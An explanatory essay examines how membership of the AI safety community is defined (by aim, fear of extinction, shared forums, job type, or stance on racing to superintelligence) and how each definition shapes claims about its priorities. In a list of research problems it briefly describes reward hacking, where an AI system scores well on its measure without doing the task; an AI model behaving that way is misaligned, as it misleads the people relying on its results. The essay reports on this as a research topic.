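# Who counts as the AI safety community, and what its actions show about its priorities

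## What is the AI safety community, and what kinds of work does it do?

The term "AI safety community" usually refers to the people and organisations that work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. They include machine learning researchers, lawyers, policy staff, campaigners, forum writers and the donors who fund many of them. The community has no official membership, so anyone who makes a claim about its priorities has to decide first whom to count. People seldom state their choice, though much of the disagreement about priorities depends on it.

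One such argument took place in March 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where many of these researchers publish. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, posted an essay there saying that the community had fixated on the technical problem of getting AI systems to serve their operators' goals and had given too little weight to institutions. He argued that solving this problem would be enough for safety only if AI's wider effects on society caused no catastrophe and the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible, and he doubted both conditions. He wanted the community to put government capacity, transparency and disaster preparedness first. He attributed its technical focus partly to most of its members having trained to solve well-posed technical problems.

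Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, answered in the comments that Casper seemed to have a different group of people in mind. He pointed to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had moved from technical research to governance, to the funder Open Philanthropy, and to the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. His impression was that 80,000 Hours steered people towards governance and outreach about as much as towards technical work, though he said he did not know the actual ratios. If those organisations belong to the community, it was already doing much of what the essay asked for. Casper replied that he was speaking to a specific audience, such as the leading AI companies and their allies, which is a narrower group than the "AI safety community" of his essay.

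### From online forums to government institutes

Organised concern about AI as a threat to human survival dates from around 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, founded the body now known as MIRI. For much of its history MIRI, based in Berkeley, did mathematical research on how to make a very capable AI pursue the goals people intend; it has since turned to policy and communications. Many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings led them to enter the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The other early figure is Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher. In a 2003 paper he described an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, which it does at the expense of everything people care about. Academic computer scientists mostly ignored both men.

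The community's discussion took place on the web. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as a site about reasoning well, and it became a place where alignment researchers post results without waiting for a journal. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones (a job in alignment research is not enough). The Effective Altruism Forum serves a similar purpose for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good. Its users discuss global health and animal welfare as well as AI, and they argue about grants and strategy more than about research results.

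80,000 Hours came out of the same movement in 2011 and is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. It publishes career guides, runs a job board, and advises people one to one, and it has come to treat AI as the most pressing problem a reader could work on. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the community produces and spreads its knowledge, argues that forums and career advice did more than spread ideas. It opens with an imaginary student who reads Bostrom, joins the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads safety papers in the evenings. It is not obvious whether that person is a member of the community, or which kind of work they should be counted under.

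Large grants arrived in 2015. In January of that year the Future of Life Institute, a young Boston non-profit, gathered about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and specialists in economics, law and ethics in Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *2015 a year in review*, nearly all of them signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial. In July the institute chose the winners of a grant programme funded by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Kumar (2015) called the programme the first of its kind in the institute's own announcement, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. The institute's Max Tegmark (2015) wrote in *And the winners are…* that the winning teams would study questions in computer science, law, policy and economics. The first big round therefore included governance research, though the list of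 subjects doesn't show how the money was divided between them.

Open Philanthropy became the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its approach to AI was cautious at first. Staff paused their inquiry into the subject when they heard about the coming conference, and resumed it after attending (GiveWell, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*). On 18 November 2025 the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Among its reasons were that it was by then advising many donors besides Good Ventures, and that outsiders still confused it with Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). As part of the change, it turned its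 internal programmes into funds that other donors can join, and replaced its central grants database with a list of featured grants for each fund. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had supported field-defining work in "alignment, control, and governance" since 2015.

The research agenda of those years was more technical than the list of first grants would suggest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, set out five problems, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats as the point where philosophical worries became a technical programme:

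- negative side effects, or damage a system does on the way to its goal
- reward hacking, where a system scores well on its measure of success without doing the task
- scalable oversight, or supervising a system when people cannot afford to check everything it does
- safe exploration, or trying out new actions without causing a disaster
- robustness to distributional shift, or behaving well in conditions unlike those of training.

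None of the five is about laws or institutions. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) likewise describes a field that started with alignment and later widened, in response to critics, to include subjects such as technical AI governance.

The phrase "AI safety" has had some influence on whom people count as part of the community. A founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people in the community adopted the phrase around 2015, partly to gain legitimacy by including ordinary problems such as self-driving car crashes. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, the same writer said that most people had until recently used "AI safety" as the name for *technical* work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Someone who learned the phrase in that sense would naturally think of the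 AI safety community as technical researchers, and might not include a policy lawyer with the same worries.

Governance work existed before ChatGPT, but it grew quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how talk of AI as an existential risk became regular news and policymakers in Europe and the United States turned to the community for answers. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. In 2025 both institutes dropped "safety" from their names, with the British one becoming the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes hired from the community but were not entirely part of it. Yarin Gal, a research director at the British institute, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential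 safety" researcher, according to a former colleague in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*.

DeepMind gave researchers room to work on alignment in the early 2010s, and OpenAI and later Anthropic also built safety teams. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that AI companies and non-profits now do an increasing share of safety research. It also reports that from about 2022 companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what their staff could publish. Public papers therefore leave out some of the companies' work. People also move between companies, non-profits and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and then became head of safety at the US government's AI safety institute.

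Observers disagree about what sort of group the AI safety community is. The Transformer article calls it small and homogeneous, while Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists But Its Impact Is Uncertain* finds members from around the world and from a range of disciplines. Definitions of the field differ too. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a definition based purely on aim, which includes any research project intended to prevent or reduce harm from AI.

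### Four kinds of work

Technical alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. One well-known example is a method for training a system on human preferences, which Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. The researchers use many such choices to train a second model to predict which behaviour people will prefer, then train the system to score well on that prediction. The person never has to define good behaviour, which nobody knows how to do for many tasks. Developers later used versions of this method to turn raw language models into usable assistants. Casper cites the method among the community's investments whose net benefit for safety he doubts.

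Alignment is one part of technical AI safety, the category that grant databases and headcounts tend to use. Technical AI safety also includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and control (limiting the harm a model could do even if its goals turn out to be wrong). A figure for technical safety therefore covers more than alignment, but people who argue about priorities often treat the two as the same.

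AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use AI. Several leading developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what precautions they will take if a model has them. Drafting or criticising such a framework is governance work, even if no government is involved. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper sharply critical of the community, attributes the shape of these frameworks to how the community assesses catastrophic harm, and objects that they are designed internally rather than through democratic deliberation. It counts governance researchers, as well as alignment researchers, as members of the community.

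Outreach means informing or persuading the public, journalists and politicians, and it includes advocacy and protest. ControlAI, a campaign group, runs the Direct Institutional Plan to address the risk of extinction from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Gabriel Alfour (2026), who originated the plan, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most lawmakers and members of the public have never heard of the danger, so telling them plainly matters more than finding respectable ways to persuade them. Much governance work is less public, and an expert who comments on the wording of a standard may never address the public.

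The fourth kind, field-building, is recruiting, training and connecting people to do the other three. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines it as work aimed at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" AI safety as an intellectual community. A typical program, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Which of the other kinds of work field-building supports depends on where the trainees go, and that can change without any change in the amount recorded as field-building spending. In an April 2025 LessWrong discussion, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, one participant mentioned that ML4Good, a training course, was about to turn from a technical bootcamp into a governance one.

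### Work that fits two headings

Evaluations are the clearest case of overlap between technical and policy work, because they take engineers to run even when their purpose is entirely about policy. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance by setting it a series of hacking tasks in a sealed computer environment and counting how many it completes. A researcher can use the result to see whether a new training method made the model safer, and an official can use the same result to judge whether the developer has met its legal duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models.

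How an organization's work is classified can matter a great deal. In his reply to Casper, Byrnes cited METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced models and began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, as a sign that the community does more than technical alignment. But a headcount that sorted staff by their daily tasks would probably put METR's researchers under technical safety, which would make METR evidence for the other side. Byrnes also cited research, funded by a British government agency, on hardware that could enforce rules about how AI chips are used. Engineers would build this hardware for a governance purpose, and work of this sort is called technical AI governance.

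Funders' categories also blur the line between outreach and governance. Coefficient Giving sorts its AI grants into technical safety research, governance and policy, and capacity building, with no separate heading for outreach, according to *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, an entry in My Research Connect's grants directory. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the funder's call for people to start new organisations, lists advocacy in the same item as policy development and advising. The funder could therefore count a campaign to inform legislators as governance.

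Individuals are no easier to sort. One commenter on Casper's essay worked on technical safety because he thought he was best suited to it, but gave almost all his donations to governance.

In a LessWrong discussion in April 2025, two participants disagreed about how many of the forum's posts about AI concerned governance. One, responding to a complaint that the forum neglected the subject, went through a sample of these posts and judged 34 per cent clearly relevant to governance and another 12 per cent possibly relevant. The other judged the same posts by their titles alone and got 12 to 15 per cent. The first had counted any post with a bearing on policy, even if its main subject was something else, while the second had looked for posts about policy itself.

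## Who counts as a member?

Different writers have used people's goals, fears, colleagues, jobs and policy positions to decide who belongs to the AI safety community. Each test produces a different list of members, and so a different picture of what the members work on.

### Anyone trying to reduce harm from AI

The widest definition comes from two philosophers, Jacqueline Harding of Stanford and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, regardless of the size of the harm or the researcher's discipline. A study of hate speech from chatbots qualifies, as does a philosophical argument about power-seeking machines, a proposal to license large training runs, or a study of harm to the workers who process training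 data.

The definition is somewhat narrower than it sounds, because it excludes work whose main purpose isn't to reduce harm. Much research on who may legitimately hold power through AI falls outside it, as does research on justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed, or on how technology could allow new forms of political representation. Even some scholarship on bias may not qualify. A philosopher who asks whether fairness can be measured at all is questioning something that harm-reduction research usually takes for granted.

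Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked but often use another in practice. They borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's *manifest* concept, which its members take themselves to be using, and its *operative* concept, which determines how they actually classify cases. A researcher might say that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, but treat a paper on racial bias in face recognition as part of some other field.

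Some sources define AI safety broadly but emphasise existential or catastrophic risk. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, as the two philosophers point out, defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. The EA Forum's *AI safety* topic page describes the study of ways to reduce risks from AI in general, then gives a reading list on why AI might be an existential risk. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines AI safety as a broad effort that includes organisational processes and governance standards, with alignment as one technical part, but also says the mission of "AI safety and alignment research" is to ensure that catastrophic failures never occur. These writers aren't necessarily being inconsistent, since one can define a field broadly and care most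 about its worst case. Still, a person's stated definition is a poor guide to whom they will count as a member.

The two philosophers reject two narrower conceptions in use. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. They object that this would arbitrarily exclude much work that everyone already regards as AI safety. Research on robustness and interpretability consists largely of experiments on existing models, and its results apply to small harms as much as to large ones. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on.

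They also imagine two papers that report similar experiments, but only one claims that the results will carry over to more capable future systems. On the Catastrophic Conception, only the paper that makes this claim is safety research. The people likely to make it already accept the Catastrophic Conception, so the rule would admit researchers for their beliefs rather than their findings.

On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce them. This definition covers work on robustness or on detecting abnormal inputs, but excludes licensing proposals and arguments about whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, because neither uses an engineer's methods. Some people who invoke safety engineering want a broad field. Laura Weidinger and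 colleagues, whom the two philosophers cite, hoped it would bring ethics and safety researchers together by studying AI systems along with the societies that use them. But on the stricter reading a lawyer can't be a member, and anyone who counted members this way would find a technical community because they had excluded everyone else.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge the three conceptions by two tests. A good concept of AI safety should explain why its standard examples belong to a single field, and people's use of it should help to reduce harm from AI. They argue that the Safety Conception passes the first test because an argument about power-seeking and a method for spotting abnormal inputs are both meant to reduce harm. To apply the second test, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the conceptions. The one organised around harm in general can choose its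 projects and expert advisers purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The other two have to pass over some useful projects because the harm is too ordinary or the methods are not engineering. A narrow definition might also help AI companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone will worry that if bias, privacy and extinction all belong to one field, work on preventing extinction could lose money and attention to the rest. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority. A community that ranks projects by the harm they prevent will still put that work first if it does the most good, and if it doesn't, putting it first was a mistake. They suspect that other work would do more good.

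This answer works for the community Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine, which ranks its projects correctly. A real funder can see the harm from a biased hiring program much more easily than it can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say that technical work is easier to assess when it concerns systems that exist. A separate field could therefore protect research that deserves priority but would lose out in an open competition. Whether it would do so depends on how well people can compare such different harms, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't establish.

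Their definition is also limited as a way to count members, because it covers research projects and applies to campaigners and grantmakers only by analogy.

### People who fear for humanity's survival

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger, a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, uses the term "AI x-safety" for the community of people concerned that AI might be an existential risk, and he describes himself as a long-time member. Under this definition, an engineer, lawyer or campaigner who shares that concern counts, regardless of job or training, but an engineer who makes chatbots more reliable only because customers want it doesn't.

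Krueger uses the extra letter because "AI safety" on its own has meant several things. People once divided it into "short-term" and "long-term" safety, which grouped research on fairness and accountability with research on stopping self-driving cars from crashing, two almost unrelated fields. The division also implied that extinction was a distant problem, which Krueger never believed. Others then popularised "existential safety" to keep the original concern from getting lost, while "alignment" became the more respectable word in some circles. One researcher told Krueger that he did alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff", though he might have said the opposite five years earlier. People whose work hasn't changed could therefore answer differently from year to year if surveyed on whether they work in AI safety.

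Concern also comes in degrees. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks it is effectively zero. The test clearly includes Yampolskiy and excludes LeCun, but there is no obvious cut-off between them. It also admits some people whom many members regard as opponents. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and they count as members if they meant it. The test excludes an illustrator who wants to stop AI companies from using her drawings, even though she may oppose those companies more fiercely than any safety researcher does.

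So are most scholars of AI ethics, and people dispute this part of the boundary most. *Studying People to Study AI* traces AI ethics and AI safety to different beginnings. AI ethics grew out of research on how algorithms affect society, and it gained momentum once systems in real use began to cause visible harm. It has its own conferences, such as FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency), and pays particular attention to the communities that AI has harmed. AI safety began with worries about extinction, and critics have accused it of excluding outsiders and neglecting AI's complicated effects on society.

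A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly connect with others in their own field, and that links between the two fields are fragile. Relations are sometimes openly hostile, though many researchers ignore the other field or work in parallel with it, and some try to bring the two together. Krueger jokes that ethics researchers mistake safety researchers for accelerationists (who want AI to advance as fast as possible), that accelerationists mistake them for ethics researchers, and that safety researchers want to be friends with both.

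Policymakers also disagree about what counts as AI safety. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American policy documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination and bias as safety problems and recommends independent audits. SB 1047, a California bill that was before the state's governor when Wang wrote, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial damage, so a model could satisfy one document and fail the other. Kamala Harris raised the same issue at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain when she asked whether explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman they threatened.

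Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that different groups can work on together without agreeing on what it is. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used "safety" to cover civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons, which allowed people with very different worries to support it. On this view, nobody needs to settle who is in the AI safety community. That may suit people drafting an executive order, but calculating what share of the community works on governance requires a count of its members.

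A practical alternative is to let people place themselves. For *Studying People to Study AI*, researchers surveyed 93 experts and asked only that they identify themselves as working on research relevant to AI safety or ethics. They wanted to include independent researchers, governance practitioners who may not publish, and people who felt excluded by narrower definitions. They also dropped the two camps and asked each person to choose one of four research areas:

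| Main research area | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Technical | 32 |
| Sociotechnical (how AI works among people and institutions) | 26 |
| Governance | 25 |
| Normative (ethics and values) | 10 |

About a third of these people were technical researchers, but the share in the whole field may differ. The researchers recruited mainly by contacting attendees of one conference who had published or held senior positions, then looked for more people in underrepresented areas as needed. About 71 per cent of the respondents worked in academia, so the sample probably misses much of the technical staff at AI companies. *Studying People to Study AI* shows that self-identification can't settle who counts as a member by itself, because somebody first has to decide whom to ask.

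### People who share forums, funders and ways of thinking

In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed, an information scholar, and four colleagues at Princeton argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the long-term future should weigh heavily in what we do now) have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. On this account, people become members by taking part in the community's activities, not just by worrying privately about extinction.

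The researchers set out to find which social, intellectual and organisational practices keep the community going. They first traced the origins of three ideas: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself. They then analysed four sites where members develop these ideas and pass them on:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI's progress
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions.

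They used these sites to show how moral convictions turn into technical proposals and policy recommendations. The study also describes how the FTX Future Fund, a grant programme backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, strengthened many of the community's organisations in 2022 before FTX went bankrupt. A companion project by Ahmed and her colleagues looked at the working practices of people in alignment.

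This test includes people in both technical and policy work, because the community's members are spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. It leaves out AI ethics, which the researchers treated as a parallel community and chose not to explore in depth. It probably also leaves out people who came to the same worries by another route, because it depends on which four sites the researchers chose. A civil servant who fears a catastrophe but has never read LessWrong or applied for a grant would not appear at any of them.

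The paper got a muted reception when someone shared its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one of the places it describes. One reader complained that the introduction was hard to get through and listed what the researchers had done without making the main point clear. The person who had posted it replied that it wasn't their paper, and the only other comment was about formatting. Commenters objected to the writing, but nobody disputed that such a community existed or that they were part of it.

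Outside observers partly support the idea of a distinct group. Transformer describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem separate from academia. Tech Policy Press points out that members differ in how much they stand to gain from the spread of AI. Both descriptions can be true, since people with different financial interests can read the same forums.

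Insiders disagree about how close the ties between groups must be for them to count as one community. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, argued on LessWrong that people in AI safety tend to adopt strategies that increase their own power. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, objected that Ngo had lumped together quite separate groups. He thought Lightcone and MIRI did not belong with Open Philanthropy and Constellation, a Berkeley centre for AI safety researchers. He said Open Philanthropy could not fund Lightcone at all. Another commenter explained that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had ruled out grants to organisations that build the "rationalist" community around sites like LessWrong. Habryka also said that he thought most of what effective altruists did about alignment was harmful, and that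 he had tried to get the effective altruism community to shut down or disappear.

Ngo replied that this was like an Episcopalian insisting on having nothing to do with Baptists, since differences that seem enormous to insiders look small to everybody else. He argued that any grouping of organisations will meet the objection that some local difference is crucial, yet people usefully speak of the US government as one power even though Republicans and Democrats are always fighting. He suggested asking how fiercely the factions fight and how many policies they support in common. Safety researchers, ethics researchers and accelerationists, he said, attack one another in major newspapers and through legal measures, which was far harsher than anything he had heard of within AI safety. He added that when it mattered, most of the safety groups supported interpretability research, AI legislation and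 efforts to make the public and policymakers aware of the risk.

Habryka accepted that it sometimes makes sense to treat the groups as one, and said this would have been a better description a few years earlier, before FTX collapsed. He thought Ngo was underestimating the hostility. Habryka also assumed they would both regard OpenAI as separate, but Ngo wasn't sure, because safety-minded people had done some of its best work on making models more capable and because it had once been the most prominent organisation talking publicly about AI risk. At least one reader became less inclined to group Lightcone with the others.

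The dispute affects the argument between Byrnes and Casper because Byrnes had cited MIRI and Open Philanthropy together as evidence that the community already did a good deal of governance work. If the two organizations belong to separate communities, MIRI's change of course is not evidence about the priorities of the people Open Philanthropy supports. But Habryka's best evidence concerns Lightcone, and the funding ban did not obviously extend to MIRI. By Ngo's test of shared policies, the case for grouping MIRI with Open Philanthropy is fairly good. Finding out how close the two are in practice would require looking at their grants and staff.

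### People in particular lines of work

Another approach is to list the jobs the community does. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who claimed no expertise and wanted feedback, divided it into four overlapping groups and compared each to part of the US government.

| Group | What its members do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Work out which plans would best prevent an AI catastrophe, and forecast AI's progress | The president's executive office |
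| Governance | Study how institutions make decisions about AI and recommend specific policies | The State Department |
| Technical | Study AI systems and develop safer ones | The federal cybersecurity agency |
| Movement building | Recruit people, fund them and help them work together | The government's recruitment service |

The writer gave Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, as an example of a strategist, and Paul Christiano as an example from the technical group. A person could belong to several groups, and in rare cases to all four.

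A reader asked why strategy should be separate from governance, since people in governance already think about the overall plan. He preferred three categories: governance, alignment and field-building. The writer answered that a lot of work fitted only under strategy, such as forecasting when very powerful AI will arrive. The choice affects any comparison between technical work and governance, because governance looks larger when it includes forecasters and people who set priorities than when they have their own category, even though the work is the same.

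No group covers outreach, so it is unclear where someone who organises protests belongs. They might count under movement building if they recruit volunteers, or under governance if they lobby legislators. Grantmakers do have a place, because all funding for AI safety is classed as movement building.

The list alone can't really serve as a test of membership. The writer described all four groups as people working to prevent an AI-related catastrophe, so anyone on the list has already qualified by their concern or aim. A scholar of algorithmic bias may build software and advise legislators, as some members do, and still fall outside every group.

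### People who would race and people who would not

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) that people who call themselves members have increasingly split into two camps over whether to race to superintelligence. People in Camp A want to race safely. They usually say that someone is bound to build it, because of capitalism, weak regulation or competition with China, and that it had better be their own company or country. People in Camp B don't want anyone to race, because they expect the result to be uncontrollable, or to end in tyranny or human extinction.

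Tegmark thinks the second of two public statements separates the camps. People from both camps, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the first, a 2023 statement on extinction. The second, in 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Tegmark personally invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign it, and none did.

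Tegmark also says that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments and self-regulation by companies, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines, which a manufacturer can't sell until independent experts have approved them. He says these standards would still allow powerful AI tools but would hold back superintelligence until someone could show that it met them.

A missing signature is weaker evidence than this suggests. Tegmark himself reports that an employee of a leading AI company would have signed but feared for his career. In the comments, an OpenAI employee who supported thoughtful regulation said he hadn't signed because he found the statement too vague to put into practice and expected a prohibition to drive development into secrecy. He added that some of his colleagues had signed a petition in favour of SB 1047, a binding law of the kind Tegmark associates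 with Camp B.

Another commenter had signed the 2023 statement and would gladly have signed the scientific condition of the 2025 one, but he disliked making the decision depend on public support. He pointed out that seat belts and the smallpox vaccine had been unpopular too. Anyone who checked only the list of names would take all of these people for members of Camp A. Opinions also change, and some of the chief executives who did not sign in 2025 called for slower AI development in 2026.

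Several readers wanted more than two categories. One proposed a third group for people who were unsure whether anyone could align superintelligence or stop the race, and who therefore wanted both efforts to have enough resources. Another called this group "fake", meaning that almost nobody who claimed the position should be taken at their word, for instance by a funder, though he allowed that he might be wrong. The first reader called this a valid point and tried a different division. Another participant objected that people could hold the position sincerely, even if some claimed it dishonestly. At least one participant seemed to hold it sincerely. He worked on alignment in case the race continued, and supported Camp B as far as he thought it had any chance.

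Raemon, a regular LessWrong contributor, agreed that the distinction was roughly real but worried that naming the camps would harden them and leave less room for nuanced opinions. He thought the title of Tegmark's post encouraged this by asking readers which side they were on. He also noted that the post left out the difference between people who never want superintelligence and people who would accept it once it was safe.

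Others replied that those two groups wanted the same thing for now. ControlAI, Stop AI and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, disagree about what should follow a moratorium, but one commenter placed all three firmly in Camp B. The two groups may not agree completely, because someone who hopes safe superintelligence will eventually be built has reason to oppose a measure that would rule it out for good.

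Some readers thought the division was overdue. One of them called the AI safety community a "conflationary alliance", meaning one that holds together only because its members use the same words for different things. He thought the shared label had joined people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, with people who are trying to build it, and that this difference could decide whether everyone lives. Wang describes much the same phenomenon more favourably as a boundary object, a vague common term that allows people to cooperate despite their differences. Whether that is good depends on how serious the differences are. If Camp B is right about the danger, it has little to gain from sharing a name with the companies it wants to stop.

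Technical researchers and people who work on governance can belong to either of Tegmark's camps. A lawyer, for example, might draft a company's voluntary safety framework or a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Counting only Camp B would exclude many people at AI companies, where much technical safety research now takes place, and would make campaigning organisations a larger part of the community. Counting only Camp A would have the opposite effect.

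### Five people under each definition

The table applies these tests to five people, each with a typical version of their job. Some entries are conditional, because a job title doesn't reveal what a person believes or whom they know. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write about research projects, but the table considers the aim of each person's work as a whole, which is more generous than their wording.

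| Test of membership | Anthropic interpretability researcher | PauseAI organiser | Algorithmic-bias scholar | EU AI Office official | Open Philanthropy grantmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims to reduce any harm from AI | In | In | In, unless the work is about something else, such as justice for past harm | In | In, for AI safety grants |
| Aims to prevent catastrophe from future AI | In, if the work is meant to help with future systems | In | Out | In, if working on the most severe risks | In, for grants with that aim |
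| Uses the methods of safety engineering | Probably in | Out | Out, unless testing systems for hazards | Only if assessing technical risks | Out |
| Fears an existential catastrophe | Depends on the person | In | Usually out | Depends on the person | Probably in |
| Identifies as a safety or ethics researcher | In | Probably out | In | In, if the work includes research | Depends on the person |
| Shares the community's forums, ideas and funders | Probably in | Probably in | Out | Depends on earlier career and contacts | In |
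| Does one of the four lines of work | Technical | Unclear: governance or movement building | Out | Governance, if trying to prevent a catastrophe | Movement building, perhaps strategy |
| Takes a side on racing to superintelligence | Either camp; the employer does not settle it | Camp B | Neither, unless they take a position | Unclear; enforcing binding rules does not settle it | Either camp, or the proposed third group |

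## Why is it circular to define the community by research area?

Someone who accepts only alignment researchers as members of the AI safety community will find that its members do alignment research. The argument runs as follows:

1. The members of the community are the people who do technical alignment research.
2. An observer looks at the members and finds that they do technical alignment research.
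3. The community therefore puts technical alignment research ahead of governance and outreach.

The second step only repeats the first. Suppose half of all alignment researchers resigned and went to work for legislators. Under the rule in step 1, they would stop being members, and a new survey would find a smaller community in which everyone still did alignment research. If governments hired 10,000 people to write AI laws, the rule would exclude them all. Such events could change the community's size, but the survey would always find that its members do alignment research. That conclusion might still be true, but this argument doesn't support it.

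Social scientists call a milder form of this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome under study. A researcher who studies only successful companies can't tell whether the failed ones did the same things. The problem is worse when research area is both the outcome under study and the only criterion for belonging to the AI safety community, because the sample then can't show what share of the community works in that area.

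Hardly anyone openly defines the AI safety community as the people who do technical research, but it is easy to assume this definition without stating it. People may take it from the phrase "AI safety", which many once used only for technical work. They may also build it into their sampling. A sample of researchers who publish at machine learning conferences will contain few lobbyists, even if nobody meant to exclude them. Others may adopt the definition only when they need to answer a counterexample. When Byrnes pointed to MIRI's governance work, someone could have replied that MIRI had left the AI safety community when it stopped doing technical research. Casper instead named a narrower group, the leading AI companies and their allies. They employ policy staff as well as engineers, so a claim about their priorities can be tested.

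### Why people draw the line where they do

Philosophers have long asked what separates science from everything else. Karl Popper answered that a theory is scientific only if evidence could in principle refute it, a test that the argument above would fail. The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, pointed out that other people routinely settle the question in practice. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and America's National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Gieryn proposed studying "boundary-work", his term for how scientists themselves draw the line. They credit science with selected characteristics that distinguish it from some other activity, often when they want money, authority or independence.

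The characteristics scientists attribute to science depend on whom they want to be distinguished from. John Tyndall, who lectured on science in Victorian London, presented it as a matter of observable and useful facts when he competed with the clergy for public respect, but as pure theory when his rivals were engineers, whose steam engines seemed to owe little to scientists. Gieryn found a similar shift in a 1982 report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences. The panel separated basic university research from military technology when it argued against government controls on publication, but stressed the connection between them when it argued for more funding.

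Boundary-work can also keep rivals out. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists refused to recognize phrenologists, who claimed to read people's abilities from bumps on the head, as scientists. The phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the Edinburgh School of Arts or form their own section of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, though some of their ideas later became part of physiological psychology. Gieryn expected the same tactics to be useful in disputes between specialties within science.

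People who argue about AI safety have similar incentives. A critic who thinks the community neglects governance has a stronger case if governance staff don't count as members, and a defender has a stronger case if every official who works on AI does. Both can be honest, because AI safety includes both technical and policy work. Gieryn refused to accuse his scientists of bad faith for a similar reason, which was that science is both pure and applied. A motive for choosing a definition is a good reason to ask for the definition before seeing the numbers, even though it doesn't make the definition wrong.

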